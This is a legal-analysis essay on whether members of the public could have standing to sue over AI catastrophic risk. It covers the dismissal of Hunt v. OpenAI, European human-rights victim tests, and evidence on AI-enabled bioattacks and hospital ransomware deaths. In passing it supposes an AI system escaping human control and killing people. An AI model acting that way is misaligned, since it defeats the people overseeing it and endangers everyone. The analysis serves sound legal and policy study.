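Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and scholar, spent two years trying to get Hawaii's legislature to create an Office of AI Safety and to apply the precautionary principle to AI, but his proposals failed early. In May 2025 he sued OpenAI in federal court, representing himself. He explained in *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, published in Scientific American, that he wanted a pause rather than a permanent ban. OpenAI would have had to keep its products out of Hawaii until it adopted safety measures it had once endorsed, such as devoting 20% of its computing resources to safety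 research.

OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. Its lawyers argued that regulating AI was a political question for Congress and the president. According to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025), they also argued that public nuisance law doesn't cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product.

Judge Jill Otake of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) on 17 September because Hunt lacked standing, so she did not decide the political question. She applied the ordinary federal rules, which require a claimant to show an injury that is concrete, particularised, and either actual or imminent. The defendant's conduct must have caused the injury, and a court order must be likely to remedy it.

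Hunt had said that in Hawaii, professional jobs "could face" disruption and AI systems "may misappropriate" Hawaiian culture, among other harms. Otake underlined each "could" and "may" in these passages. She held that a threatened injury has to be "certainly impending" and that Hunt had offered only a chain of possibilities. She also found the economic and social harms too general to count as concrete.

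Particularised injury means harm that affects the claimant in a personal and individual way. Hunt had not shown how the risks would affect him "differently from how other Hawai‘i residents would be affected". He relied on his expertise in AI safety and his years of advocacy, and said that Hawaii's supreme court accepts such grounds. Otake answered that federal courts are stricter. In one of the precedents she cited, *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1988), a computer specialist at Stanford had sued because he feared that an automated American missile-launch system would start a nuclear war. The appeal judges told him that his professional insight was irrelevant without a personal stake.

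The order Hunt wanted would not have helped much either, because it would have removed OpenAI from Hawaii while other companies with comparable systems carried on there. Hunt pointed out that OpenAI dominated the market, and cited *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge the federal government's failure to regulate greenhouse gases although it was unclear how far regulation would slow global warming. Otake distinguished that case because Congress had specifically authorised such challenges, which relaxed the usual requirements, whereas nobody had authorised Hunt's.

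The ruling is weaker authority on mass death than it first appears. Hunt cited experts who had warned of extreme risks, but the passages Otake picked out as speculative were about jobs, tourism, language, security and misinformation, not deaths. A claimant who feared death could easily show that the injury was concrete. Whether it was imminent would still be disputed, and particularity might be even harder to show, because extinction would affect every resident, whereas job losses could affect only some.

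Hunt also brought a claim under Hawaii's public trust doctrine, a constitutional duty to protect natural resources. Of his five claims, only this one relied on something like a positive obligation. Otake dismissed it for good because the duty binds the state and its agencies, and Hunt had sued a private company.

She gave him until 8 October to rewrite the other four because he could conceivably plead a better injury. He filed an amended complaint and asked again for an order against OpenAI. On 9 October she told the company to respond (Mealey's, *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025)). OpenAI replied that possible future harms are not an injury, and that shutting it out of Hawaii would not cure them anyway (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025)). No later ruling has come to light. The September order is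 therefore not a final decision that no resident could ever have standing.

### The "town hall" case

Otake supported her view that Hunt was airing policy concerns by citing *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), which she described as a complaint about AI's risks to humanity. But the complaint was mainly about the use of personal data. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Beat Proposed Class Action Over Web Scraping* (2024) explained that the claimants accused OpenAI and Microsoft of breaking privacy and property laws by taking this data from the internet to train their models.

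In a two-page order, Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the complaint and criticised its length and digressions. These included more than three pages on copyright, although the claimants made no copyright claim, according to a news report republished by ciplawyer.cn (2024). He accepted that AI might raise grave concerns for society, but told the claimants they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". He gave them 21 days to file a revised complaint.

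The line will probably be quoted in other AI cases. It shows that a judge may lose patience with a complaint that spends pages on the future of humanity when those pages have little to do with its legal claims. But nobody had asked Chhabria to decide whether someone who fears death from AI has standing, so a government lawyer who cited *Cousart* on that question would be overreading it.

### A French complaint about Covid-19

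The closest parallel at the European Court of Human Rights is a case about Covid-19, a danger that was certainly real. The disease had killed more than 15,000 people in France by the time Renaud Le Mailloux, a resident of Marseille, applied to the Court in April 2020. He complained that the government was failing to protect the lives of the French population by restricting access to tests, preventive measures and some treatments.

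A doctors' union and two individuals had already asked France's highest administrative court to order the government to supply masks, provide mass testing and let doctors give at-risk patients a combination of hydroxychloroquine and an antibiotic. Le Mailloux intervened to support them. The judge refused the request in March.

In the European Court of Human Rights' *Le Mailloux c. France* (2020), three judges unanimously rejected Le Mailloux's application. They accepted that states have a positive obligation to protect life in matters of public health, but didn't decide whether France had met it, because they held that he wasn't a victim and that his complaint was an *actio popularis*, a claim brought on behalf of the general public. ECHR Blog's *ECHR Decides the First Case Regarding Covid-19 Measures* (2020) noted that this was the Court's first decision on such measures, so other Europeans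 who objected to them could also learn from it what they would have to prove.

Le Mailloux said that a serious illness made him very vulnerable. This might have supported a good application, but he gave the Court no information about the illness. He didn't explain how a shortage of tests or masks would affect someone with his condition, and he didn't say that anyone had refused him care. Taking part in the union's case didn't make him a victim either. He may have been at greater risk than most people, but he hadn't shown it, so his application was only a general attack on French pandemic policy.

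A member of the public who complains about AI would face the same objection, to which there are two possible replies. One is that Le Mailloux had another legal remedy. The judges told him that if a hospital ever refused him treatment, he could challenge the refusal in the French courts. It made sense to let him wait because a pandemic reaches people one at a time, but waiting would not help against extinction-level risk.

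The other reply is about the link between the general danger and the individual. Most people who caught Covid-19 survived it, so evidence about the French population did little to show what would happen to Le Mailloux. Human extinction would by definition kill the applicant, who would need no medical records to prove it. This argument works only for extinction-level risk. Somebody who feared an AI-assisted epidemic that killed a million Europeans would, like Le Mailloux, have to show why he or she was likely to be one of them.

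### Could the risk to one person be large enough?

A danger shared by everyone can still be large for each person, because it isn't divided among them like a tax. The figures below illustrate this by showing what follows if a given probability is right, but they are not evidence that it is.

Suppose someone faces a 10% chance of being killed by AI over the next ten years, and that the risk is the same every year. If *P* is the probability over *n* years, the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*). With *P* at 0.1 and *n* at 10, this is about 1.05% a year. Dividing by ten gives 1%, which is slightly too low because a person has to survive one year to be at risk in the next. The real risk would almost certainly vary from year to year, and might be concentrated in a few years, but the average is good enough for a comparison.

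Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, suggested in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) that a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is intolerable for members of the public who have it imposed on them for the wider benefit of society. For workers, the suggested limit is 1 in 1,000. These limits are guidelines for regulators and don't give anyone a right to sue. The regulator also expects companies to reduce risks that are already below these limits, as far as is reasonably practicable.

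A yearly risk of 1.05% is about 105 times the limit for the public, which is 1 in 10,000 a year. A 0.1% chance of death spread over ten years would also reach that limit. The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 converts to roughly 1 in 20,000 a year, which is below the limit, so the outcome of a claim depends heavily on whose estimate the court accepts.

Now compare a member of the public with someone who lives next to a dangerous chemical plant. All the figures are invented.

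| Person | Yearly risk of death from the danger | Average for the whole population | How many times the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour of the plant | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10 million | 2,000 |
| Member of the public, if AI risk is 10% over ten years | about 1 in 95 | about 1 in 95 | 1 |
| Member of the public, if AI risk is 0.1% over ten years | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

The person threatened by AI in the middle row is about 50 times more likely to die than the plant's neighbour, yet the neighbour would find it much easier to show a personal stake. The size of a risk is separate from how much it distinguishes the person facing it. Raising the probability of an AI catastrophe increases the risk in the second column but leaves the last column at 1. Better evidence about AI will therefore never show how Hunt differs from the people around him, which is what Otake asked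 him to show.

### Is everybody highly exposed?

Taken literally, the first part of the high-intensity test requires the risk to the applicant to be "significant", but not greater than the risk to other people. An applicant could fairly argue that a 1% yearly chance of death is significant even if their neighbours face it too.

The judges' account of how they would apply the test suggests that not every member of the public could claim. The European Court of Human Rights also considers whether a risk is localised or general, and a test meant to limit who can claim would be pointless if everybody could pass it. The judges rejected the four Swiss women's claims because membership of a vulnerable group wasn't enough, even though heatwaves kill people in their group more often than others. Somebody with no particular vulnerability seems unlikely to do better under the same test.

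The Court does let almost anyone claim in one area, secret surveillance. If a state's system can intercept any user's communications and national law offers no effective way to challenge it, a user doesn't have to show any personal risk of being watched. A claimant in an AI case could point out that the public also knows little about what happens inside AI laboratories, and that national courts may offer no remedy.

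The comparison probably fails, because the Court's reasoning depends on an effect that people already feel. People who suspect that the state is listening speak less freely now, even if it isn't. An AI system that might kill people in 2030 doesn't interfere with their lives now, unless a court counts fear as interference. The Court has also been reluctant to extend the exception. In *Casarini v. Italy* (2024), it refused to apply it to a man who complained that the authorities had failed to protect his personal data in a tax database from misuse. In a Greek case, it held that being a citizen with a vote wasn't enough to challenge a law restricting the publication of opinion polls.

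A member of the public would therefore most likely fail the test on exposure, although its wording leaves room to argue otherwise. How far a danger shared by everyone should prevent a claim is a broader question of principle.

### Are the existing safeguards inadequate?

The second part of the test, a pressing need for individual protection, depends on whether existing measures are missing or inadequate. Whether someone counts as a victim therefore depends partly on the state of AI regulation. This is awkward because the court would also decide at the end of the case whether the state has done enough, so a claimant has to prove a good part of the complaint before being allowed to make it.

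Someone in an EU country could not say that there are no measures. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks", protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The risks listed in the Act's preamble include help with chemical and biological weapons and loss of human control. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require the developer to make the model safer. It can also restrict a model or remove it from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

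The claimant would have to argue that these powers are too weak or come too late. A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before it releases a model. The duties mainly concern models placed on the European market, so a company that kept its most dangerous model in California for its own research might escape them. That is a serious gap if the danger arises during development. Still, the Commission has had its powers for only a few months, and a court would be reluctant to call them inadequate before seeing how it uses them.

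The EU isn't a party to the Convention, so the defendant would have to be a member state such as France. The French government could reply that it has handed supervision of these models to the Commission, and that EU law limits its freedom to impose stricter rules. The Strasbourg court doesn't let states escape their duties by transferring powers to the EU. But since *Bosphorus v Ireland* (2005), it has presumed that EU law protects rights well enough when a state is only doing what EU law requires.

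A British claimant would find it easier to claim. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, found that British regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block the release of any they consider too dangerous. According to its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, existing laws apply mainly once someone uses a system, which puts the responsibility on users instead of designers. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, has no statutory power. The committee wanted a new law, a single regulator able to punish wrongdoing, and prior approval for some high-risk systems.

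The government answered in November. According to SCL, a British society for technology law, it has not committed to an AI bill, a statutory regulator or a statutory basis for the institute, and will keep the present framework under review. This exchange is close to ideal for a claimant, because Parliament's human rights committee told ministers which powers were missing and they declined to promise them.

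It is only a partial answer, because the committee's published summary is largely about automated decisions, privacy, discrimination and the difficulty of getting redress. Alex Sobel, its chairman, said the matter was "fundamentally" about people knowing when AI is used in decisions that affect them. A government lawyer would point out that none of this is a finding that British people are at risk of death. Sobel also said that no country has an adequate approach to AI, which would help a claimant in Paris but makes it harder to argue that Britain has fallen below an accepted standard.

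The word "individual" in the test is harder to satisfy. If Britain's safeguards are inadequate, they are inadequate for 69 million people, and it is not obvious that this creates a need to protect any one of them in particular. The claimant could respond that the Swiss women failed on this point because the judges thought public measures and reasonable personal precautions could relieve the effects of heat on them. A person can stay indoors during a heatwave but can do little at home about an AI system that has escaped human control. If this part of the test depends on whether people can protect themselves, a member of the public might satisfy it and still lose on exposure.

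### What could a European state do about a company in California?

Most of the leading developers are American, and the United States is not a party to the Convention. A claimant would generally have to sue the state where they live. In *Duarte Agostinho v Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), six young people in Portugal brought a climate complaint against Portugal and other European states, and the Court held that the other states had no jurisdiction over them. Someone living in Lyon could not complain to the Court that the United Kingdom fails to regulate Google DeepMind, even though the company has its headquarters in London.

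A claimant's own state can control what foreign companies sell on its territory, and large American companies do adapt to European regulators, at least when the change costs them little. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and new age checks. More recently, the UK's competition authority announced that Meta had changed the terms of Muse, its AI agent, to make them fairer to British consumers (SCL).

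But the power to keep a product out of a country protects people there only from what happens when they use it. While ChatGPT was unavailable in Rome, OpenAI could go on developing models in San Francisco. Otake objected to Hunt that OpenAI's competitors would have stayed in Hawaii. A European government could add that a system able to kill everyone in Hawaii or Italy wouldn't need to be on sale there.

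Some American claimants have tried to avoid Hunt's problem. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported that nonprofits in California sued five developers together in late 2026, and asked for an order against further development of the most advanced models instead of a local sales ban. Such an order would do far more than anything a judge in Honolulu could have given Hunt, although it wouldn't stop developers in China. The nonprofits also chose a state court, where the federal standing rules that defeated Hunt don't apply. Florida's attorney general, who doesn't have to show personal injury, has asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight.

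No court in Europe can easily give an order like that against a Californian company. The Strasbourg court can't, since it rules only on what states have done and normally lets them choose how to comply. But the Convention doesn't separately require that the judgment be likely to remedy the injury. A claimant could rely on the "real prospect" standard from the Swiss climate judgment, which is closer to what Hunt hoped to get from *Massachusetts v. EPA*.

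Whether a state could meet that standard depends on the catastrophe. A government can prepare hospitals for an epidemic and protect its power grid against a cyberattack wherever the AI model came from, so it could be at fault for failing to do so. These steps would achieve little against a system capable of killing everyone. To prevent that, the state would have to influence developers abroad, through the EU's market rules or an international agreement, and a court would find it very difficult to determine what one medium-sized country's efforts would have changed.

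The Netherlands is an exception. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and the Dutch government controls exports of those machines. A Dutch claimant could argue that her government has leverage over AI development in California that almost no other government has. But she would be asking judges to direct trade policy towards allied countries because of a disputed risk. The government's lawyers would surely reply that nobody can predict how other countries would react, as the Canadian judges said about cruise missiles.

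## Are some people more exposed to an AI-enabled biological attack?

Doctors can often say in advance who is most likely to die if they catch a disease. If somebody used AI to start an epidemic, a person with a weak immune system might be far more likely to die than their neighbors, and could prove it with medical records. Tamlyn Hunt did not have this argument in Hawaii.

Older people, people with weakened immunity and people who cannot be vaccinated could argue that a disease released in an attack would be more likely to kill them. Health workers could argue that they would be more likely to catch it.

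### Who was most likely to die of Covid-19?

Covid-19 is a useful comparison because it has produced more data than any other recent epidemic. Age made by far the biggest difference to whether an infected person died. *The SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*, a research review, cites estimates by Levin and colleagues, based on 27 studies, of the infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die: 0.01% at age 25, 0.4% at 55, 4.6% at 75 and 15% at 85. An infected 85-year-old was about 1,500 times as likely to die as an infected 25-year-old. The gap looks smaller when researchers use wide age bands. *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates derived from serological data vary with income* (Rickards and Kilpatrick, 2023) puts the rate in New York City in spring 2020 at 0.06% for people aged 18 to 45 and 4.7% for those over 75.

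Weakened immunity also raised the risk of dying from Covid-19, though less than extreme age did. Among people in England with a recorded infection in 2022, Covid-19 killed 1.1% of those with weakened immunity and 0.2% of the rest, according to *COVID-19 Mortality Among Immunocompromised Individuals is Consistently High Compared with Non-Immunocompromised Individuals*. These percentages are not adjusted for age, which may explain part of the gap. *Outcome of COVID-19 in hospitalised immunocompromised patients* adjusted for age, vaccination and other illnesses, and found that the odds of dying in hospital were 1.44 times as high for British patients with weakened immunity as for other patients. Among vaccinated hospital patients in the United States, the odds were 1.87 times as high (*Protecting the vulnerable*). Hospital figures understate the difference because people with weakened immunity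 were also more likely to need hospital care.

People with weakened immunity still faced a higher risk from Covid-19 after vaccination. Among people in England who had had at least three doses, those with weakened immunity were hospitalised with Covid-19 about four times as often as the population overall (*Fully Vaccinated Individuals with Immunocompromised Conditions (IC) are Still at Increased Risk*). The fatality rate fell by more than 90% in every age group in England between early 2021 and February 2023 (*The real-time infection hospitalisation and fatality risk across the COVID-19 pandemic*), but deaths among people with weakened immunity fell more slowly than among others (*Uptake, effectiveness and safety of COVID-19 vaccines in individuals at clinical risk*).

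The vaccine study counts more than 500,000 people with weakened immunity in England, while the 2022 mortality study found that they made up 3.9% of its sample, which would mean nearly 1.9 million. The two studies evidently define weakened immunity differently, so a court would want to know which definition an applicant was using.

The other two groups are harder to compare. People who cannot have a vaccine are at a disadvantage only once one exists, and nobody would have one in the first months of an epidemic caused by a new pathogen. Health workers made up about a fifth of the recorded cases in the 2003 SARS outbreak, according to the World Health Organization. But good protective equipment reduces their risk, so a government could say that a remedy is available. A health worker without it would have a complaint about the hospital more than about AI.

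### Would an engineered pathogen kill the same people?

These death rates describe one virus. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed unusually many people between 20 and 40, and measles is most dangerous to small children. Nobody knows which pattern a pathogen made with the help of AI would follow. Altering a known disease might also change who died of it. Where an attacker released the pathogen would affect who caught it first, and those people might be healthy commuters.

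Weakened immunity is probably a better guide to vulnerability than age, since a person who struggles to fight off infections in general would likely struggle with a new one. Even this isn't certain, because in severe Covid-19 the patient's own immune response caused some of the damage, and steroids that dampened that response saved lives.

The Strasbourg court asks for "reasonable and convincing evidence" that harm will reach the applicant personally. The applicant doesn't need to predict the pathogen exactly, but a doctor's opinion that a patient would be at high risk from most infections is weaker than one that names the disease.

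### How much does AI add?

People were vulnerable to disease long before AI, so the applicant must also show that AI makes an attack more likely. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best public experiment on this question. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people from around Boston with little or no laboratory experience worked without human guidance on tasks resembling stages in making a virus, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Half could use the internet but no AI. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

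The main result was that four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

This result, which a government would quote, is weaker than it sounds because so few people in either group succeeded. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before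 they failed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

A real attack could be harder or easier than the experiment. The organisers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But the models date from mid-2025, and developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. There is no known comparable trial with models from 2026.

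For newer models, the main evidence comes from their developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes two versions of the same model. The version for general use has additional safeguards that block certain biology tasks. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The company's assessment therefore focuses on whether a model could replace or speed up expert researchers.

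An applicant could find that classification useful, but it is Anthropic's own judgement. A company may also treat a model as dangerous as a precaution, without having shown that it is. MCNAIR calls for independent risk assessments and reports that Anthropic is not known to have introduced an automated test for expert-level danger since May 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before release, so an applicant has no official British pre-release test to compare with Anthropic's view.

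This evidence is weak compared with the climate science in the Swiss case. The European Court of Human Rights normally requires proof "beyond reasonable doubt", although a set of strong and consistent inferences can be enough. The court is more flexible when only the government has the information that could prove the applicant right or wrong. The applicant could ask for the same flexibility here but would have less justification, because AI companies hold most of the information and the government may not have it.

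### Why the four Swiss women were not victims

The four women whose individual claims failed in the Swiss climate case had also argued that their age and sex put them at special risk. They were all in their late seventies or eighties when they applied in 2020, and heat is especially dangerous to women of that age. According to the figures they gave the Court, nearly 90% of Switzerland's 185 heat-related deaths in August 2018 were of older women, almost all of them over 75. Nobody disputed their evidence, and the judges agreed that the women belonged to a group particularly susceptible to climate change.

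They also had individual evidence. Ruth Schaub, the oldest, had a pacemaker. She had collapsed in her doctor's waiting room on a hot day in 2015, and had once gone to hospital after collapsing in a heatwave. She died before the judgment. Marie-Eve Volkoff Peschon had a heart condition and had to stay indoors and adjust her medication when it was hot. Bruna Molinari had asthma and a chronic lung disease, and her doctor thought it highly probable that heatwaves caused by climate change had made her health worse. Marie Budry had a medical certificate for asthma but said she had never seen a doctor about the heat.

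The European Court of Human Rights dealt with Budry quickly because she had described nothing beyond what any older woman might feel in hot weather. It accepted that heatwaves had reduced the other three women's quality of life. But none of them had a "critical medical condition" that heat might worsen and that neither Swiss public measures nor reasonable precautions of their own could relieve. The public measures included heat alerts and health advice, and the women had described their own precautions in detail, such as shopping early in the day and keeping the blinds down. They presumably meant to show how badly the heat restricted their lives, but the details also suggested that they had ways of coping.

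It is hard to see what more Schaub could reasonably have shown. Statistics can show that some older women will die in the heat, but the Court wanted to know whether this particular woman had a condition so serious that the available help would not be enough. An 85-year-old who relied on the Covid-19 figures in a claim about AI would be making the same argument that failed for the Swiss women, even though the difference in risk is enormous.

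An applicant with a stronger claim may soon test how strict the rule is. Mex Müllner, an Austrian with multiple sclerosis, also has Uhthoff's syndrome, which worsens his symptoms as his body warms. He cannot walk when the temperature is above 25°C. Verfassungsblog's *Key Implications of the Next ECHR Climate Case, Müllner v. Austria* (2026) argues that he plainly satisfies both parts of the high-intensity test. He applied in 2021, and the Court notified Austria of his case in 2024 (European Court of Human Rights' *Notification to Government of the Muellner v. Austria application concerning the environment* (2024)). He was still waiting for a decision in July 2026.

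His case might depend on what counts as available help. Swissinfo's *Austríaco com esclerose múltipla processa país por omissão climática* reports that he lives in a house designed to stay at about 20°C all year. Austria could argue that the house protects him. Müllner says he wants the government to help keep the planet habitable, not to give him air conditioning. If the judges accept that a person can be a victim even if staying indoors would protect them, applicants who fear an epidemic will benefit as well. There is little sign so far that the Court is relaxing its test for victims more generally. In another Austrian climate case, a farmer complained that drought threatened her property, and the Court remarked that she would not have been a victim even if the right to property had applied (Climate Litigation Database's *Fliegenschnee and Others v. Austria*).

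### A transplant patient with no protection

A hypothetical applicant is a woman of 60 with a transplanted lung. She takes drugs that suppress her immune system, and without them her body would probably reject the lung. Tests show that repeated vaccine doses have given her hardly any protection. She lives in a state that has joined the Convention but not the EU. The state has no rules on testing AI models for biological dangers and no plan for protecting patients like her in an epidemic. She submits a full medical file to the Court, unlike Le Mailloux, who told it nothing about his illness.

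She should have a strong case on the second part of the test, the pressing need for individual protection. Her condition is critical, and she can't relieve it by changing her habits or stopping her treatment. The government would probably say that she could stay at home, as the British government advised more than two million people in England to do in 2020. But months of isolation would be so severe that it is hard to call them reasonable, and she would still have to visit a hospital.

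The harder objection is that rules for AI companies would protect everybody, while she in particular needs measures such as a reserved supply of treatments for people whom vaccines don't help. In 2022, for example, the British government decided not to buy Evusheld, an antibody drug for such people, because it doubted how well the drug worked against new Covid variants. A patient who complained about a decision like that could point to a need that most of the population doesn't share. But her complaint would be about preparing for epidemics, whatever their cause, and she could win it without the court ordering anything about AI.

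She is likely to fail the first part of the test, high intensity of exposure. Her yearly risk of death from an AI-enabled attack is roughly *a* × *i* × *d*, where *a* is the chance that such an attack starts an epidemic that year, *i* is her chance of catching the disease if it does, and *d* is her chance of dying if she catches it. Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 1 in 1,000 and that an epidemic would infect half the population, including half of the people like her. The first row of the table uses the English death rates from 2022, and the other two rows are invented.

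| Pathogen | Death rate for most people | Death rate for her | Her yearly risk | How many times other people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like Covid-19 in 2022 | 0.2% | 1.1% | about 1 in 180,000 | 5.5 |
| Much deadlier | 30% | 60% | about 1 in 3,300 | 2 |
| Kills everyone it infects | 100% | 100% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 |

With a pathogen like Covid-19, she is at much higher risk than her neighbours, but the risk is small. With the deadlier one, her risk exceeds the 1 in 10,000 a year that Britain's safety regulator calls intolerable for the public, but she is only twice as likely to die as anybody else. If a share *f* of other infected people die, her death rate can be at most 1/*f* times theirs, because it can't exceed 100%. So the deadlier the disease, the less her illness can raise her risk relative to other people's, and for extinction-level risk it makes no difference.

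A disease that seldom killed healthy people but killed half of all transplant patients would put a transplant patient at high risk, and at much higher risk than healthy people. Such a disease is possible, and a judge might accept that. But the patient would have to explain why an attacker using AI would be likely to produce one, and there seems to be no evidence that one would.

If she did pass the test, the right to life might apply fairly easily too. In the Swiss case, the European Court of Human Rights said that once an individual qualifies as a victim, a serious risk of a significant decline in life expectancy due to climate change should also trigger Article 2. A court that used the same test for AI could also adopt this reasoning.

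### Does it matter that her illness has nothing to do with AI?

The government would object that her weak immune system already makes her vulnerable to disease in general, including influenza. On this view, she is no more exposed to an AI-enabled attack than anyone else.

She could reply that the Court asks how a danger would affect the applicant, and doesn't require the danger to have caused the applicant's vulnerability. Climate change did not cause Schaub's heart condition, and the judges did not object on that ground. Their list of relevant factors includes an applicant's vulnerabilities. Müllner's multiple sclerosis was not caused by emissions either. If an attack would kill her but not her neighbour, it is odd to say that they face the same risk.

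The reply is correct, but it answers only half of the objection. The Swiss women had lived through the heatwaves they complained about, and more were certain to come, so they had to prove only how badly heat affected them. The transplant patient's doctors can give evidence about *d* and perhaps *i*, but not about *a*. If the judges think the chance of an AI-enabled attack is negligible or unknowable, multiplying it by a high death rate doesn't help her.

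If an epidemic began, the threat to her would become immediate, and she could ask the Court for an emergency order like the one opponents of the Large Hadron Collider sought. The order might get her treatment or protective measures in time. She would no longer need to mention AI to obtain it, and it could not affect the AI model that had helped cause the epidemic.

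## Are some people more exposed to an AI-enabled cyberattack?

No known epidemic has been started with AI, so the transplant patient could say little about how likely an attack was. Someone who fears a cyberattack on a hospital has better evidence of how likely one is, because criminals attack hospitals every year. Researchers have also estimated how much the death rate rises when this happens.

People are exposed to a cyberattack when they depend on a computer system that attackers could break into and have no backup if it stops. Those who could most plausibly claim to be victims before an attack happens are hospital patients, people who use powered medical equipment at home, and people who rely on a single vulnerable utility.

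The evidence of greater exposure is strongest for hospital patients. Doctors need computers to see a scan or get a blood result, and a patient in intensive care can't easily go elsewhere. Location also matters. According to *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* (2024), attacked rural hospitals in the United States were four to seven times further from the nearest hospital still working normally than attacked urban hospitals were.

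People who use ventilators, oxygen machines or dialysis at home could die in a long power cut. In Britain, they could easily prove that they belong to this group, because electricity companies keep a register of customers who need power for medical reasons. But no known study has examined deaths among them during a cyberattack. A government would also say that batteries protect them during a short power cut, whatever its cause.

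The customers of one water or electricity company are a much looser group. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours, though nobody is known to have died. A claimant could cite the Italian waste case, in which living in a polluted area was enough to count as a victim. But the pollution in that case already existed, whereas a badly protected power company may never suffer an attack.

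### Do cyberattacks kill people?

On 3 June 2024 a ransomware attack crippled Synnovis, which runs laboratories for hospitals and GPs in south-east London. Ransomware locks an organisation out of its computers until it pays. The Record's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death, says Britain's NHS* attributes the attack to the criminal group Qilin. The attack disrupted more than 10,000 appointments, and one patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly, according to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*. A year later the hospital trust said several factors had contributed to the death, including a long wait for a blood test result. The trust did not claim the patient would otherwise have survived. Nobody has shown that Qilin used AI.

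The people at risk were easy to describe. NHS England's *Synnovis Ransomware Cyber-Attack* lists the affected hospital trusts and the six boroughs where the attack disrupted GP services. But about 1.8 million people live in those boroughs, so a court would be able to infer very little about the danger to any one applicant from where they lived.

A single death can't show whether attacks kill patients in general. To study this question, *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) matched a list of American ransomware attacks from 2016 to 2021 with claims to Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. The researchers compared the death rate among patients who were in a hospital when an attack began with the rate among patients whose stay there had ended shortly before. The gap between these rates overstates the harm, because patients still in hospital on a given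 day tend to be sicker than those who have gone home. The researchers therefore measured the same gap at hospitals elsewhere in the state that had not been attacked, and subtracted it from the first. They took the difference as the effect of the attack, after adjusting for things like age and illness.

Neprash and colleagues estimated this effect at 1.27 percentage points, compared with an average death rate of 3.74%. When they used hospitals that were attacked later as the comparison, the effect was 1.40 points on an average of 3.64%. These are relative increases of 34% and 38%, or about 13 to 14 extra deaths per 1,000 patients in hospital when an attack begins. The plausible range for the lower estimate is wide, at roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points.

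A government could find weaknesses in the research. In an earlier working paper with the same title, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay reported a rise of only 0.77 points compared with other hospitals in the state, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. They also found no increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some of the patients may have been close to death anyway. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health reports that only 166 of 374 attacks on American health care providers, or 44%, disrupted care. But for the 31 most disruptive hospital attacks, McGlave and colleagues found that deaths in hospital rose by 36% to 55%.

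The risk to an individual patient is small. About 4% of American hospitals suffered an attack over the six years. For someone who spends a week in an average hospital, the chance that an attack begins during the stay is about 0.04 ÷ 313 weeks, or 1 in 7,800. Multiplying this by 1.27% gives an added risk of death of about 1 in 600,000. Over a full year in the hospital, the added risk would be about 1 in 12,000, slightly below the British safety regulator's limit of 1 in 10,000. Attacks on health care providers more than doubled over the period, so the risk today may be higher.

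Patient numbers at the attacked hospitals fell by 17% to 24% in the first week, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Neighbouring hospitals took in most of the patients who went elsewhere, and Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths at those neighbouring hospitals. An attack on every hospital in a region at once would leave patients with no working hospital nearby, so the American figures may understate how many people such an attack would kill.

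None of this research shows that AI has killed anyone. The American data end in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

### What has AI changed?

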